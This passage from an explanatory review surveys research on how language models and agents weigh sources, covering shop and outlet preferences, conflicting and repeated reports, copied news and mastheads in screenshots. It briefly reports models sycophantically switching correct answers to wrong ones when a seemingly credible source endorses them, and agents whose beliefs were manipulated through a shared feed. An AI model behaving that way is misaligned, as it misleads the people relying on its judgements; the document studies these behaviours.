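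This rules out only a crude version of the idea, because a document adds equally to the count whether it praises an outlet or accuses it of abandoning journalistic standards. The collections were also stand-ins for the models' actual training data, which the developers have not published.

Song, Park and colleagues tested a different explanation in *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026). They studied agents, which are models that run their own searches and act on the results, in shopping, hotel booking and searches for academic papers rather than news. They trained three small models on pairs of products from two invented shops, rewarding them for choosing the product that better met the customer's request. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When each shop had the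 better product half the time, the models chose each shop about equally often.

The reward depended only on the products, yet the models learned to favour a shop. The Reuters corpus classifiers learned their shortcut in the same way, because a source accompanied the right answer in training. A language model might likewise come to prefer an outlet if the answers its developers rewarded tended to cite it, though nobody has yet shown that this happened.

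### Source preference in working agents

Song and colleagues also measured how much such preferences matter in ordinary use. Their twelve agents include newer models than those in the news experiments, such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash. They compared search results that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the page, and found that every agent preferred some sites and avoided others in all three fields. Ten of the twelve preferred Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

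In some pairs, one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and the agent selected only one of the two. In these pairs, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across agents and fields) when that item came from a site it preferred and the better one came from a site it avoided. It chose the worse item 2% of the time when the sites were swapped, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

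Items from different sites can differ in ways that a list of requirements misses, so Song and colleagues also swapped the labels, keeping each item's title and description and changing only the site it appeared to come from. For every agent and in every field, the same item did better under a preferred site's label. The difference ranged from 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points and was usually largest in shopping.

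Some agents justified choosing a product with no listed price by saying that the shop was usually cheap. Song and colleagues therefore tried supplying the missing price as a remedy. They took pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a preferred shop and one from a shop the agent avoided, and added the same acceptable price to both. They also tried instructing the agent either that the shop's web address had no relation to the price or that the shop it avoided was usually cheap. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the preferred shop, where 50% would mean no preference.

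| Model | No change | Same price added | Told the address is irrelevant | Told the other shop is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7 | 88.6 | 96.7 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 66.2 | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 73.9 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6 | 59.3 | 87.5 | 75.8 |

Adding the price reduced the preference in all five models, though only slightly in Qwen3.5-27B. Telling a model to disregard the source had almost no effect, much like the instruction not to be biased in the AllSides experiment. Telling it that the other shop was cheap worked better, but this replaces one preconception with another that may be false, and the prompt writer has to know in advance which shop the model avoids.

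Song and colleagues had more success with retraining. When choosing between equally suitable products, three small models initially picked Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time. After training on 5,000 pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they picked it 49.7% to 51.9% of the time. A news version would need pairs of stories in which the favoured outlet had the better article half the time and its rival had it the other half. Someone would have to judge which article was better without seeing the outlets' names.

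## Conflicting and repeated reports from named sources

In the experiments with swapped outlet names, the models compared stories that could all be true. Sources also contradict and copy one another, so a model that looks up a fact must weigh several reports. Schuster and colleagues gave models two conflicting values and asked which was right. To study repetition, Metales and colleagues gave models up to ten reports of a claim and asked whether it was true.

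### Choosing between two conflicting facts

Schuster and colleagues invented both the facts and the sources so that models would have no prior knowledge of either. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other things, altering one value in each pair, such as an architect or a date of birth. With no sources named, the 13 models chose the altered value 49% to 54% of the time, so neither version looked much more plausible than the other.

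The sources were government offices (such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), newspapers (Melvidra News Press), private individuals (Matthew Chen) and social media users (@GrantedMortal7505). In one pair, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other gave it as 14 August 1987, and the model had to answer A or B.

The model's raw probabilities for A and B, here a and b, may not add up to 1, because other tokens get some probability too. Schuster and colleagues therefore use P(A) = a ÷ (a + b) in their measure:

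source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

In an invented example, a model gives A and B raw probabilities of 0.54 and 0.36 without sources. P(A) is then 0.54 ÷ 0.90, or 0.60. Naming the Civil Registry as the source of table A and a social media user as the source of table B raises P(A) to 0.80, a preference of 20 percentage points for the registry. If the registry's table comes second and the model tends to favour whatever comes first, the registry's date might get only 0.30 without sources and 0.46 with them, a preference of 16 points. The average over both orders is 18 points.

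An 18-point preference does not necessarily change any answer. In this example, the model chose the date from whichever table came first, the registry's or the other one, with or without sources.

All 13 models favoured a value with any kind of source over one marked "No source available". When both values had sources, 11 of the 13 models ranked government offices and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The models' combined ranking puts government offices first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. This ranking stayed the same when Schuster and colleagues reworded the instruction or used numbers instead of letters for the answers.

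This order can't reflect the sources' records, because they had none. An official-sounding name was enough.

Every model also favoured sources with larger audiences, choosing newspapers with a stated circulation of 25,000 to 600,000 over those with 100 to 5,000, and social media users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. To test whether the models were simply favouring larger numbers, Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. Academic titles, age, gender and style of username made little difference.

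When the only evidence is two invented sources, the best answer is arguably that nobody can tell. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it less than 4% probability on average, with or without sources. Only two models ever gave it more than 50%. Naming the sources lowered Qwen2.5-32B's figure from 59% to 46% but raised Qwen2.5-14B's from 46% to 56%, so sources did not consistently make models more likely to answer. Eleven models ranked the four kinds of source in the same order as they had without the option.

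### How repetition reverses the order

Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the less trusted side. A government office supplied one value, and social media users supplied the other in three arrangements. The table shows the average change in source preference for each arrangement, compared with one user and one table.

| Support for the social media value | Average shift (percentage points) |
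|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 |

When the table appeared twice, every model favoured the social media value, even if both copies came from the same user. When two users shared one table, the models still favoured the government office's value. A second copy from the same user had about five times the effect of a second user, although only the second user's agreement might be real evidence.

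Schuster and colleagues compare this with the illusory truth effect in people, who tend to rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it before. The source names still had some influence, since repetition had an even stronger effect when neither value had a source.

One version of the prompt told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model went back to its original order of sources.

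Retraining worked better. Schuster and colleagues tried it on Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models, using an unchanged copy as a "teacher". The model in training, the "student", read pairs of tables with one table repeated, and training moved its probabilities towards those the teacher gave without the repetition. A smaller part of the training kept the student close to the teacher on pairs without repetition, to preserve its source preferences while removing its bias towards repeated information.

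The training examples used newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government offices and social media users. When a government office was compared with no source, the shift due to repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. The preference for the government office also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5, so the student kept 72.5% of it. When a government office was compared with a social media user, the shift fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. Gemma's original preference in that comparison was only 3.4 points, so even a small shift could reverse it.

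The test prompt also told the student to assess the sources' credibility, so these gains come from both the training and the instruction. Schuster and colleagues point out that, in a setting this simple, software could have deleted the duplicate tables before the model read them. Copied news stories are harder to remove because newspapers shorten and rewrite them.

### How much a reprint should count

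Copying is common in the news. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 articles for near-duplicates and matched 18.9% of them to articles from another outlet. They grouped the matched articles into 12,243 chains of copies, most of which involved two outlets, though 165 involved between 11 and 50. Of the 150 pairs they classified, 27 were false matches that shared only standard text, such as a login page. The search also missed many copies that lay outside the sample, which was about 28% of the full collection. The software compares five-word sequences, so it detected none of 600 rewrites by language models.

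Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each independent report multiplies the odds by four. One report makes the claim 80% likely. If three outlets investigated separately, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or more than 98%. If two of them reprinted the third's report, the odds are still 4 to 1.

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that each underlying observation should count once, however many reports pass it on, so a report that only relays an earlier one does not change the log-odds.

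### Three reprints and four models

Metales and colleagues tested whether models count copies of a report as confirmation, using 80 false claims about people who don't exist. Each report was a single sentence, such as "Ta Tasken was born in the city of Lima", under the name of an invented outlet like the Metro Tribune or Riverside News. They prompted the model to act as a careful fact-checker and answer True or False.

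The table gives the percentage of false claims that each model accepted. Copies are identical reports, from different outlets unless otherwise stated. The note identified all the reports as reprints of one wire story, to be counted as one source. The table of origins listed the same wire-story number beside each outlet, without any instruction.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
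|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Ten copies | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three different wordings | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies and the note | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Ten copies and the note | 51 | 57 | 20 | 0 |
| Three copies and a table of origins | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |

Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since they had no information to check either kind against. The percentages therefore measure how persuasive the reports were, and give little indication of how well the models would check claims they had information about.

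Metales and colleagues compared conditions using exact McNemar tests, adjusted for making 112 comparisons. These tests use only the claims where a model's answer changed and calculate how likely such an uneven split would be by chance. When three copies replaced a single report, phi4 switched to True on 55 claims and to False on none, which is very strong evidence of an effect. The evidence for Llama's increase was just as strong. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to True on 22 claims and away from it on 12, which is not a significant difference. Flash already judged nearly every claim True after one report, so copies could hardly increase that number.

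Forcing the models to choose an answer does not explain the effect, because it persisted when Metales and colleagues also allowed "Unsure". With that option, phi4 answered True to 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies of the report. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 11% and 59%.

The outlets' names affected the two smaller models even though they were invented. Llama accepted 71% of the claims when three outlets printed the same sentence and none when one outlet printed it three times. This is close to the opposite of what Schuster and colleagues found, although their 13 models included the same 3-billion-parameter Llama. In their experiment, one user repeating a table was enough to make models choose its value. The tasks differ in several ways, and either the question (choose a value, or accept a claim) or the format (a full table, or one sentence) could explain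 the difference. A model's response to repetition in one task evidently does not reliably predict its response in another.

Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length does not explain phi4's drop, because it still accepted 93% of claims when three copies were mixed with seven unrelated reports. Part of the drop came from answers that ran past the length limit and were counted as rejections. Excluding those answers raises phi4's ten-copy acceptance rate from 50% to 61%, still well below 90%.

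The note about shared origin had no significant effect on phi4 or Llama. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected, accepting 64% of the claims after one unlabelled report but none, not even the true ones, when the note said that three reports were really one. Its acceptance fell from 100% to 36% when a note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story. Falsely describing identical copies as independent in a note did not significantly raise acceptance in any model.

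Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's overreaction came from the True-or-False format. When it could also answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims after a single unlabelled report. A screening system that allows only two answers may turn such reasonable doubt into a verdict that the story is false.

### Identical reports from Reuters, AP and BBC News

Metales and colleagues repeated the three-report tests with Reuters, AP and BBC News in place of the invented outlets. The table again gives the percentage of false claims accepted.

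| Reports and outlets | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, invented outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Identical, Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69 | 55 | 100 | 50 |
| Different wordings, invented outlets | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Different wordings, Reuters, AP and BBC News | 34 | 95 | 100 | 97 |

When the reports are identical, the drops for phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (35 and 26 points) are significant. The other differences between famous and invented names are not significant.

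Those two drops show that famous names do not always make a report more believable to the models. Both phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly all of the differently worded reports, which supports the suggestion by Metales and colleagues that the identical text looked suspicious. If the models had merely doubted that three world-famous organisations would write about somebody unknown, they should have rejected the differently worded reports too. The drops occurred only when famous names were combined with identical text. A more direct test would credit the same sentence to Reuters and two local papers, since news agency reports normally spread that way.

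However, the experiment gave famous names few chances to raise acceptance. Flash accepted every claim from three invented outlets, and phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted almost every differently worded one. Llama's acceptance rate had plenty of room to rise but didn't, though with only 80 claims, the margin of error on each figure is up to 11 points either way, which could hide a modest effect. The biggest gap is that Metales and colleagues did not test one report from a famous outlet on its own. A name like Reuters had the most room to raise acceptance there, since phi4 accepted only 21% of claims after one report from an invented outlet.

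The invented outlets also had ordinary newspaper names, so the comparison was between famous newsrooms and plausible unknown ones. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred newspapers to private individuals, which is compatible with this result. Their models also had to choose between two conflicting sources, so a slight preference could decide the answer, whereas nothing in the prompts about Ta Tasken contradicted the claim.

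Descriptions of a source as reliable do seem to persuade recent models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took multiple-choice questions that models had answered correctly and added a statement endorsing a wrong answer. The four models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, switched to the wrong answer far more often when the statement came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or several independent sources that agreed, than when it came from the user. They also switched more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. These prompts explained why the source deserved trust, while the prompts with Reuters, AP and BBC News relied on what the models already knew about those outlets.

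### When the prompt states where each report came from

The models that counted copies as confirmation all date from 2025 or earlier. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested newer models on fictional disputes, such as where an object is or who has it, and asked them which of two conflicting accounts to support. They told the models which original record each message came from. They first repeated a message supporting one account, then had a second messenger pass on the same record, and finally gave the second messenger a separate record. Each column of the table shows how many percentage points one of these steps added to the share of choices for that account.

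| Model | Message repeated | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | +8.3 | +20.0 |

Separate evidence had the largest effect in all five models. Each record should count once, so a repeated message should change nothing. GPT-5.4 came closest to this rule. Claude Opus 4.7 still gave noticeable weight to repetition. GPT-6 Sol also departed from the rule, because repetition moved it in the opposite direction from new evidence.

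Models did not always use what they knew about which source was better. In another test, Zhang and colleagues stated how often each source had been right before, then swapped the two records. GPT-6 Sol always supported the account from the source with the better record. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time when asked, but swapping the records did not affect which account it supported.

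Small models can learn to discount relayed reports. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini on groups of prompts that linked each report to the one it came from. The training penalised a model if its log-odds moved when a report added no new observation, or if a new observation moved them by the wrong amount. After eight relays of the same evidence, the log-odds of models with ordinary training had drifted by 1.0 to 1.1, enough to raise a probability of 50% to about 73%. With the new training, the drift was 89% to 91% smaller, and the models still responded to new observations about as accurately as before.

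Both experiments supplied the origin of every report, whereas printed agency copy may carry no credit.

### Removing copies before the model reads them

When several models read the same copied reports, polling them does not replace identifying the copies. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared a feed accepted rumours more than half the time, even with a majority vote or a judge that could see the original material.

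Metales and colleagues instead grouped the reports into chains of copies and showed the model only the earliest report from each chain. They tested this on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims, but the model saw only each outlet's name and the inserted sentence. To catch rewrites, they extracted the names, numbers, dates and quotations from each article and treated a later article as a copy if fewer than 40% of its details were new. The table shows the percentage of false claims the model accepted.

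| How the false claim spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| Rewrites by phi4 | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| Two outlets in collusion | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |

The result for reprints overstates how well the test works, because the same software had found those chains. The results for rewrites don't have this problem, but a language model produced those rewrites under instructions to keep every name and number. When journalists rework an agency story or press release, they usually add names and figures of their own, and the test recognised only 17% of such articles as copies.

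Removing copies also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama, because repetition had made Llama more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones. The method did not help when two outlets told the same lie without copying each other, because their reports looked like separate sources.

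## Mastheads and logos on screenshots of the same article

In the experiments on copied reports, the outlet's name was a line of text in the prompt. People also share news as screenshots, where the name may appear as a banner, a logo or a web address. Liao and Cao made screenshots in which they could change each of these separately. They asked vision-language models, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?", so their results show how models rate a source and are only indirect evidence of whether models think a story is true.

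They wrote six articles on uncontroversial subjects (a reservoir, a telescope, a battery, coral, a railway and vaccine storage) and gave the pages four kinds of masthead:

- no masthead at all
- the name of an invented outlet
- the name of a real outlet, in the same lettering as the invented one
- the logo of a real outlet, with the name hidden

The New York Times, Reuters, the Guardian and the BBC appeared on a page styled like a broadsheet newspaper. The other four real outlets, the Daily Mail, the Daily Mirror, the Sun and the National Enquirer (an American supermarket tabloid), appeared on one styled like a tabloid. Liao and Cao recorded the log-odds of Yes over No for each image and averaged them over the six articles. They also asked for a credibility score from 1 to 7, but dropped these scores because they were unusable.

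### Eight names and eight logos

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model Liao and Cao studied most closely. The percentages are the same log-odds converted into the probability that the model answers Yes.

| Outlet | Name as text | Logo alone |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | +6.32 (99.8%) | +4.76 (99.2%) |
| Reuters | +5.80 (99.7%) | +6.00 (99.8%) |
| The Guardian | +4.42 (98.8%) | +4.63 (99.0%) |
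| BBC | +3.91 (98.0%) | +5.92 (99.7%) |
| Daily Mail | +1.48 (81%) | −0.12 (47%) |
| Daily Mirror | +1.06 (74%) | +0.94 (72%) |
| The Sun | −0.66 (34%) | −0.67 (34%) |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 (1%) | −1.08 (25%) |

The names span 10.91 points of log-odds, so the odds of Yes were about 55,000 times higher for the New York Times than for the National Enquirer. Much of that range doesn't change the answer, since the probability of Yes was at least 98% for all four broadsheet names.

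The pages without a masthead serve as a baseline for whether a name helped or hurt, which Hovland and Weiss did not have. The baseline score was +0.41 for the broadsheet page and −0.58 for the tabloid page. Compared with the baseline, the New York Times's name added 5.9 points and the BBC's 3.5. The Daily Mail's name added 2.1 points and the Daily Mirror's 1.6, so two of the four supposedly disreputable names made the page look more credible. The Sun's name made almost no difference, and the National Enquirer's lowered the score by 4.0 points.

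Liao and Cao attribute the whole range to changing only the masthead. That holds within each group of four, but the page style also changes between the groups. Changing the style alone made a difference of 0.8 points with a generic masthead and 1.0 with none, while the average gap between the groups was 5.8. The names must account for most of that gap, because the Daily Mail and the National Enquirer were 6.1 points apart on the same tabloid page.

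Eight outlets are also a small sample. Liao and Cao report a p-value of 0.0001 for the gap between the groups, but there are only 70 ways to divide eight outlets into two groups of four, so a test that reshuffled whole outlets could not give a p-value below about 0.014. They must have reshuffled individual images. Their test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap between these eight outlets, but it is much weaker evidence that other reputable and disreputable outlets would show the same gap.

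The pattern held after some changes to the images. Spanish versions of the articles gave nearly the same range, and Chinese versions gave a smaller one (7.15) in almost the same order. Real screenshots of seven of the outlets' websites also ranked in nearly the same order, from +5.69 for the New York Times to −3.56 for the Sun. Real pages differ in their stories and pictures as well as their names, which may be why the Sun scored so much lower on its own website than on the invented page.

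### Whether a logo is a separate cue from a name

The logos produced a similar order to the names, but over a narrower range. The National Enquirer's name lowered the score much more than its logo did. The BBC's logo scored 2.0 points above its name, but this only raised the probability of Yes from 98.0% to 99.7%. The Daily Mail's difference was smaller, at 1.6 points, yet it changed the answer from a fairly confident Yes to a marginal No.

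Liao and Cao conclude that the model recognises an outlet in two separable ways, by its name and by its visual identity. They say that the logos contained no readable brand text, but this is hard to accept for the BBC, whose logo is its three letters in separate blocks. Many newspapers' logos are also just the title in a distinctive typeface. For such outlets, the comparison is between the name in plain lettering and the name in the outlet's own lettering.

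Even a logo with no letters may convey the source's name to a model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, tested whether models reported text in purely pictorial logos. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL reported nonexistent text in 53% to 56% of them, and the older LLaVA-1.6 in 66%. Shown the golden arches alone, models reported the word "McDonald's", often stating that it was visible. Telling them to extract only visible text did not stop this.

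Li and colleagues studied commercial brands and did not ask about credibility, but their results suggest that a model may convert a familiar logo into something close to the name before it answers. The table shows different results for logos and names, so the conversion is imperfect, at least in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A weak score for a logo could mean that the model recognised the outlet with less certainty, which would explain why the National Enquirer did better when only its logo appeared.

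### Outside ratings that have since changed

To check whether the model's ranking of the outlets was reasonable, Liao and Cao compared it with Media Bias/Fact Check's factual-reporting scores as of June 2026. The rank correlation was 0.88, but with only eight outlets, the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00.

The largest disagreement was over the Daily Mail, which Liao and Cao think the model overrates. On Media Bias/Fact Check's scale, where lower scores mean more factual reporting, the Daily Mail scored 7.1, the Daily Mirror 6.0 and the Sun 5.0. The model ranked the three in the opposite order.

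Media Bias/Fact Check later revised two ratings, bringing its ranking closer to the model's. In October 2026 it rated the Daily Mail "Mostly Factual", with a score of 4.4 and medium credibility, and wrote that the paper's standards were "stronger than our previous review suggested". In November it gave the Daily Mirror 4.0, also "Mostly Factual". Replacing just these two scores raises the correlation from 0.88 to 0.95. The rankings still differ in the order of two adjacent pairs, with the model placing the New York Times above Reuters and the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror.

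The Sun's score was questionable from the start. Liao and Cao list 5.0 and a low tier, but Media Bias/Fact Check's *The Sun UK* (2016), last updated in November 2024, gives it 5.9 and medium credibility. Correcting this would not change the order, but the National Enquirer would then be the only one of the four tabloids with a low credibility rating.

A second rater, Ad Fontes Media, also places the Daily Mail in the middle. Its analysts have rated more than 460 pieces from the outlet, with an average reliability score of 31.66 (*Why is Daily Mail where it is on the Media Bias Chart?*). The scale runs from 0 to 64, and scores above 36 are generally good while scores below 24 are generally problematic (*Reuters Bias and Reliability*). Reuters scores 44.95.

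The claim that the model overrates the Daily Mail now looks weak. An 81% probability of Yes may still be too high for an outlet with a middling record, but this is hard to judge because the question allows only Yes or No and raters' scores don't convert into probabilities.

### A good name on a badly sourced article

Liao and Cao next compared the effect of the name with that of the quality of the evidence. They wrote two versions of each article with the same facts and nearly the same length. The well-sourced version attributes its statements to named people, refers to public records and hedges its claims. The poorly sourced version relies on anonymous sources, cites no records and uses sensational language. Each version appeared under all eight names, for a total of 96 images.

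| | Well-sourced text | Poorly sourced text |
|---|---|---|
| High-rated outlets | +4.87 (99%) | +1.58 (83%) |
| Low-rated outlets | −1.00 (27%) | −4.21 (1%) |

A poorly sourced article under a reputable name was much more likely to get a Yes than a well-sourced article under a disreputable one. Better sourcing still helped a good deal, adding about 3.2 points under either kind of name, so the model took good evidence into account even from outlets it rated poorly.

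The size of each effect can be calculated from the four averages. The high-rated outlets average (4.87 + 1.58) ÷ 2 = 3.225 and the low-rated ones (−1.00 − 4.21) ÷ 2 = −2.605, a difference of 5.83. Averaging across outlets instead gives 1.935 for well-sourced text and −1.315 for poorly sourced text, a difference of 3.25. Liao and Cao call the ratio of the two differences, 5.83 ÷ 3.25 = 1.79, the Source-Override Index.

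They obtain it from a regression:

log-odds = β₀ + β(brand) × brand tier + β(content) × evidence quality + error

Both variables are standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since half the images fall in each category, "low" becomes −1 and "high" becomes +1. These values are two units apart, so each coefficient is half the difference calculated above, or 2.92 for the brand and 1.62 for the content. The index is the ratio of their absolute values, with a 95% interval from 1.41 to 2.36. An index above 1 means that the brand affected the answer more than the content did.

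This index depends heavily on which outlets and texts the experimenters choose. On the neutral articles, the BBC's name scored only 2.43 points above the Daily Mail's. If those had been the only two outlets, and the effect of the evidence had stayed at 3.25, the index would have been about 0.75, and the conclusion would have been that evidence outweighs the source. With only the New York Times and the National Enquirer, the index would have been about 3.4. Worse sourcing in the poorly sourced version would presumably have lowered the index.

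The National Enquirer has a large influence on the published average of −1.00. Liao and Cao describe it as the exception among the low-rated outlets because it stayed negative even with well-sourced text. This implies that the other three did not, and that the average is negative only because of the National Enquirer.

### Can the model read the evidence?

A model might favour the name because it cannot tell good sourcing from bad. To test this, Liao and Cao showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same 96 images and asked a different question: "Does this article cite specific named sources, records, or figures?"

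| | Well-sourced text | Poorly sourced text |
|---|---|---|
| High-rated outlets | +2.17 (90%) | −7.27 (below 0.1%) |
| Low-rated outlets | +2.40 (92%) | −6.99 (below 0.1%) |

The answers now depended almost entirely on the text. The coefficient was 4.71 for the evidence and −0.13 for the name, a very slight advantage for the low-rated outlets. The model could therefore detect the difference in sourcing, and the name did not distort its reading of the page.

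Liao and Cao call the result on the main question deference to the source. The control partly supports this by ruling out that the model misread the articles. But it cannot show that the model should have given the evidence more weight, because that depends on what the main question asked.

### Seven models and five cues

Liao and Cao extended the test to seven open models and four more cues in a benchmark called CueTrust. Each cue has a strong and a weak version, which they combine with well-sourced and poorly sourced text:

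- *Web address*: nytimes.com or infowars.com in the browser's address bar. InfoWars is an American site known for conspiracy theories.
- *Page layout*: a broadsheet page or one resembling a post on the social network X.
- *Byline*: the investigative reporter Bob Woodward or "a contributor".
- *Quoted authority*: a named expert who had reviewed public records, or an anonymous "person familiar with the matter".

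In these four tests the page carries a generic masthead, so that no outlet's name interferes. The table gives the index for each cue.

| Model | Outlet name | Web address | Page layout | Byline | Quoted authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.44 | 1.93 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.79 | 1.49 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| InternVL3-2B | 1.27 | 0.24 | 1.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.64 | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
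| InternVL3-14B | 1.34 | 3.13 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The outlet's name affected the answer more than the evidence did in five of the seven models, and the web address did so in four. Bylines and quoted authorities had little effect in most models. Layout mattered about as much as the evidence in InternVL3-2B and LLaVA-OV-7B, though the effect was not statistically significant in InternVL3-2B.

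Liao and Cao conclude that the models respond specifically to the identity of the outlet and not to every sign of authority. But their comparison between web addresses and bylines is uneven. For web addresses, they compared one of the most respected names in journalism with one of the least respected, and when they tested InfoWars's name on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it scored −11.1, far below even the National Enquirer. For bylines, they compared a famous reporter with an unnamed contributor, who has no bad reputation. A fairer test would compare the famous reporter with a journalist known for fabricating stories.

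The small effect of the quoted authority is also unsurprising, because the well-sourced and poorly sourced texts already differ in whether they name their sources. One more attribution adds little information.

Since the index is a ratio, it can be high because the name has a large effect or because the evidence has a small one. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has the highest index for names, but its log-odds varied by only 3.87 points across the eight names, compared with 10.90 for the 7B model. Its index is high largely because the evidence affected its log-odds so little. Someone choosing between the two models for screening would want to know the size of each effect.

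The spread between outlets generally grew with model size. In the InternVL3 family, it rose from 2.17 points to 4.62 and then 12.89. Training matters too, since LLaVA-OV-7B had a spread of only 2.27, about a fifth of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. The index for names did not grow consistently with size, because the larger models also responded more to evidence. It fell from 3.44 to 1.79 between the two Qwen models, and rose and then fell in the InternVL3 family.

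Liao and Cao also claim that larger models come closer to the human ranking of outlets, but this is the least secure of their behavioural findings. They report a correlation of 1.00 between Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ranking and "the human order", but its correlation with Media Bias/Fact Check was 0.88, so they must have used a different, unspecified ranking. They also left Gemma-3-4B out of the comparison, partly for technical reasons and partly because its ranking was scrambled. Leaving out a model because its ranking looks wrong makes the remaining models agree better.

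### Which question the models answered

Since the main question was about the source, one article with anonymous sources should lower a model's assessment of the New York Times only slightly. By that standard, an index of 1.79 does not indicate a fault. A model that gave an outlet's whole record less than twice the weight of one invented article could even be weighting the article too heavily.

The word "this" is somewhat ambiguous, so a model shown a screenshot could take the question to be about the outlet, the page or the article. A designer who writes a similar prompt for a screening system probably wants an opinion on the article, but the results suggest that the answer may mostly reflect the masthead.

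Liao and Cao tried five versions of the question on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but print the full wording of only the original. They identify the others by labels: "reliable", "trust", "flip" (which reverses the meaning of Yes and No) and "factual" (which uses different answer words). The "factual" version comes closest to a question about truth, but it is unclear from the label whether it concerns the facts in the article or the outlet's general reputation for factual reporting.

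The outlet's name affected the answers to all five versions of the question, so the effect does not come from a general tendency to say Yes. The spread between outlets was 10.92 points with the original question but 3.30 to 4.58 points with the other four. The order of the outlets also varied. Its correlation, apparently with the original order, was 0.88 for "reliable" and "factual" but only 0.48 for "trust" and 0.52 for "flip". Liao and Cao describe the order as stable, which is hard to reconcile with the last two figures.

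Another result supports the view that the wording of the question explains much of the effect. When Liao and Cao told the model to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore which outlet had published it, the index fell from 1.79 to 0.05. Scores for poorly sourced articles under reputable names fell from +1.58 to −6.67, which corresponds to a drop in the probability of Yes from 83% to about 0.1%. The effect of better sourcing under the same name rose from 3.3 points to 8.0.

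Khan and colleagues had found that telling models not to be biased made little difference to which articles they picked. Telling a model to ignore the outlet may differ because it changes the task. A model warned about bias still has to choose among articles, but one told to ignore the outlet can no longer judge whether the outlet is trustworthy, so it has to judge the article. Liao and Cao interpret the drop as evidence that the model can weigh content but by default does not. The drop is at least as consistent with the model giving reasonable answers to two different questions.

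Neither answer is a judgement of whether the article is true. The well-sourced and poorly sourced versions contain the same facts, so they are equally true. A model that rejects the second version is responding to weak sourcing, which is a reason for doubt but doesn't show that the article contains an error. To learn whether a masthead makes a model rate false news as true, an experimenter would have to put the same masthead on true and false articles and ask the model whether their main claims are true.

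### Logos and authority in other kinds of image

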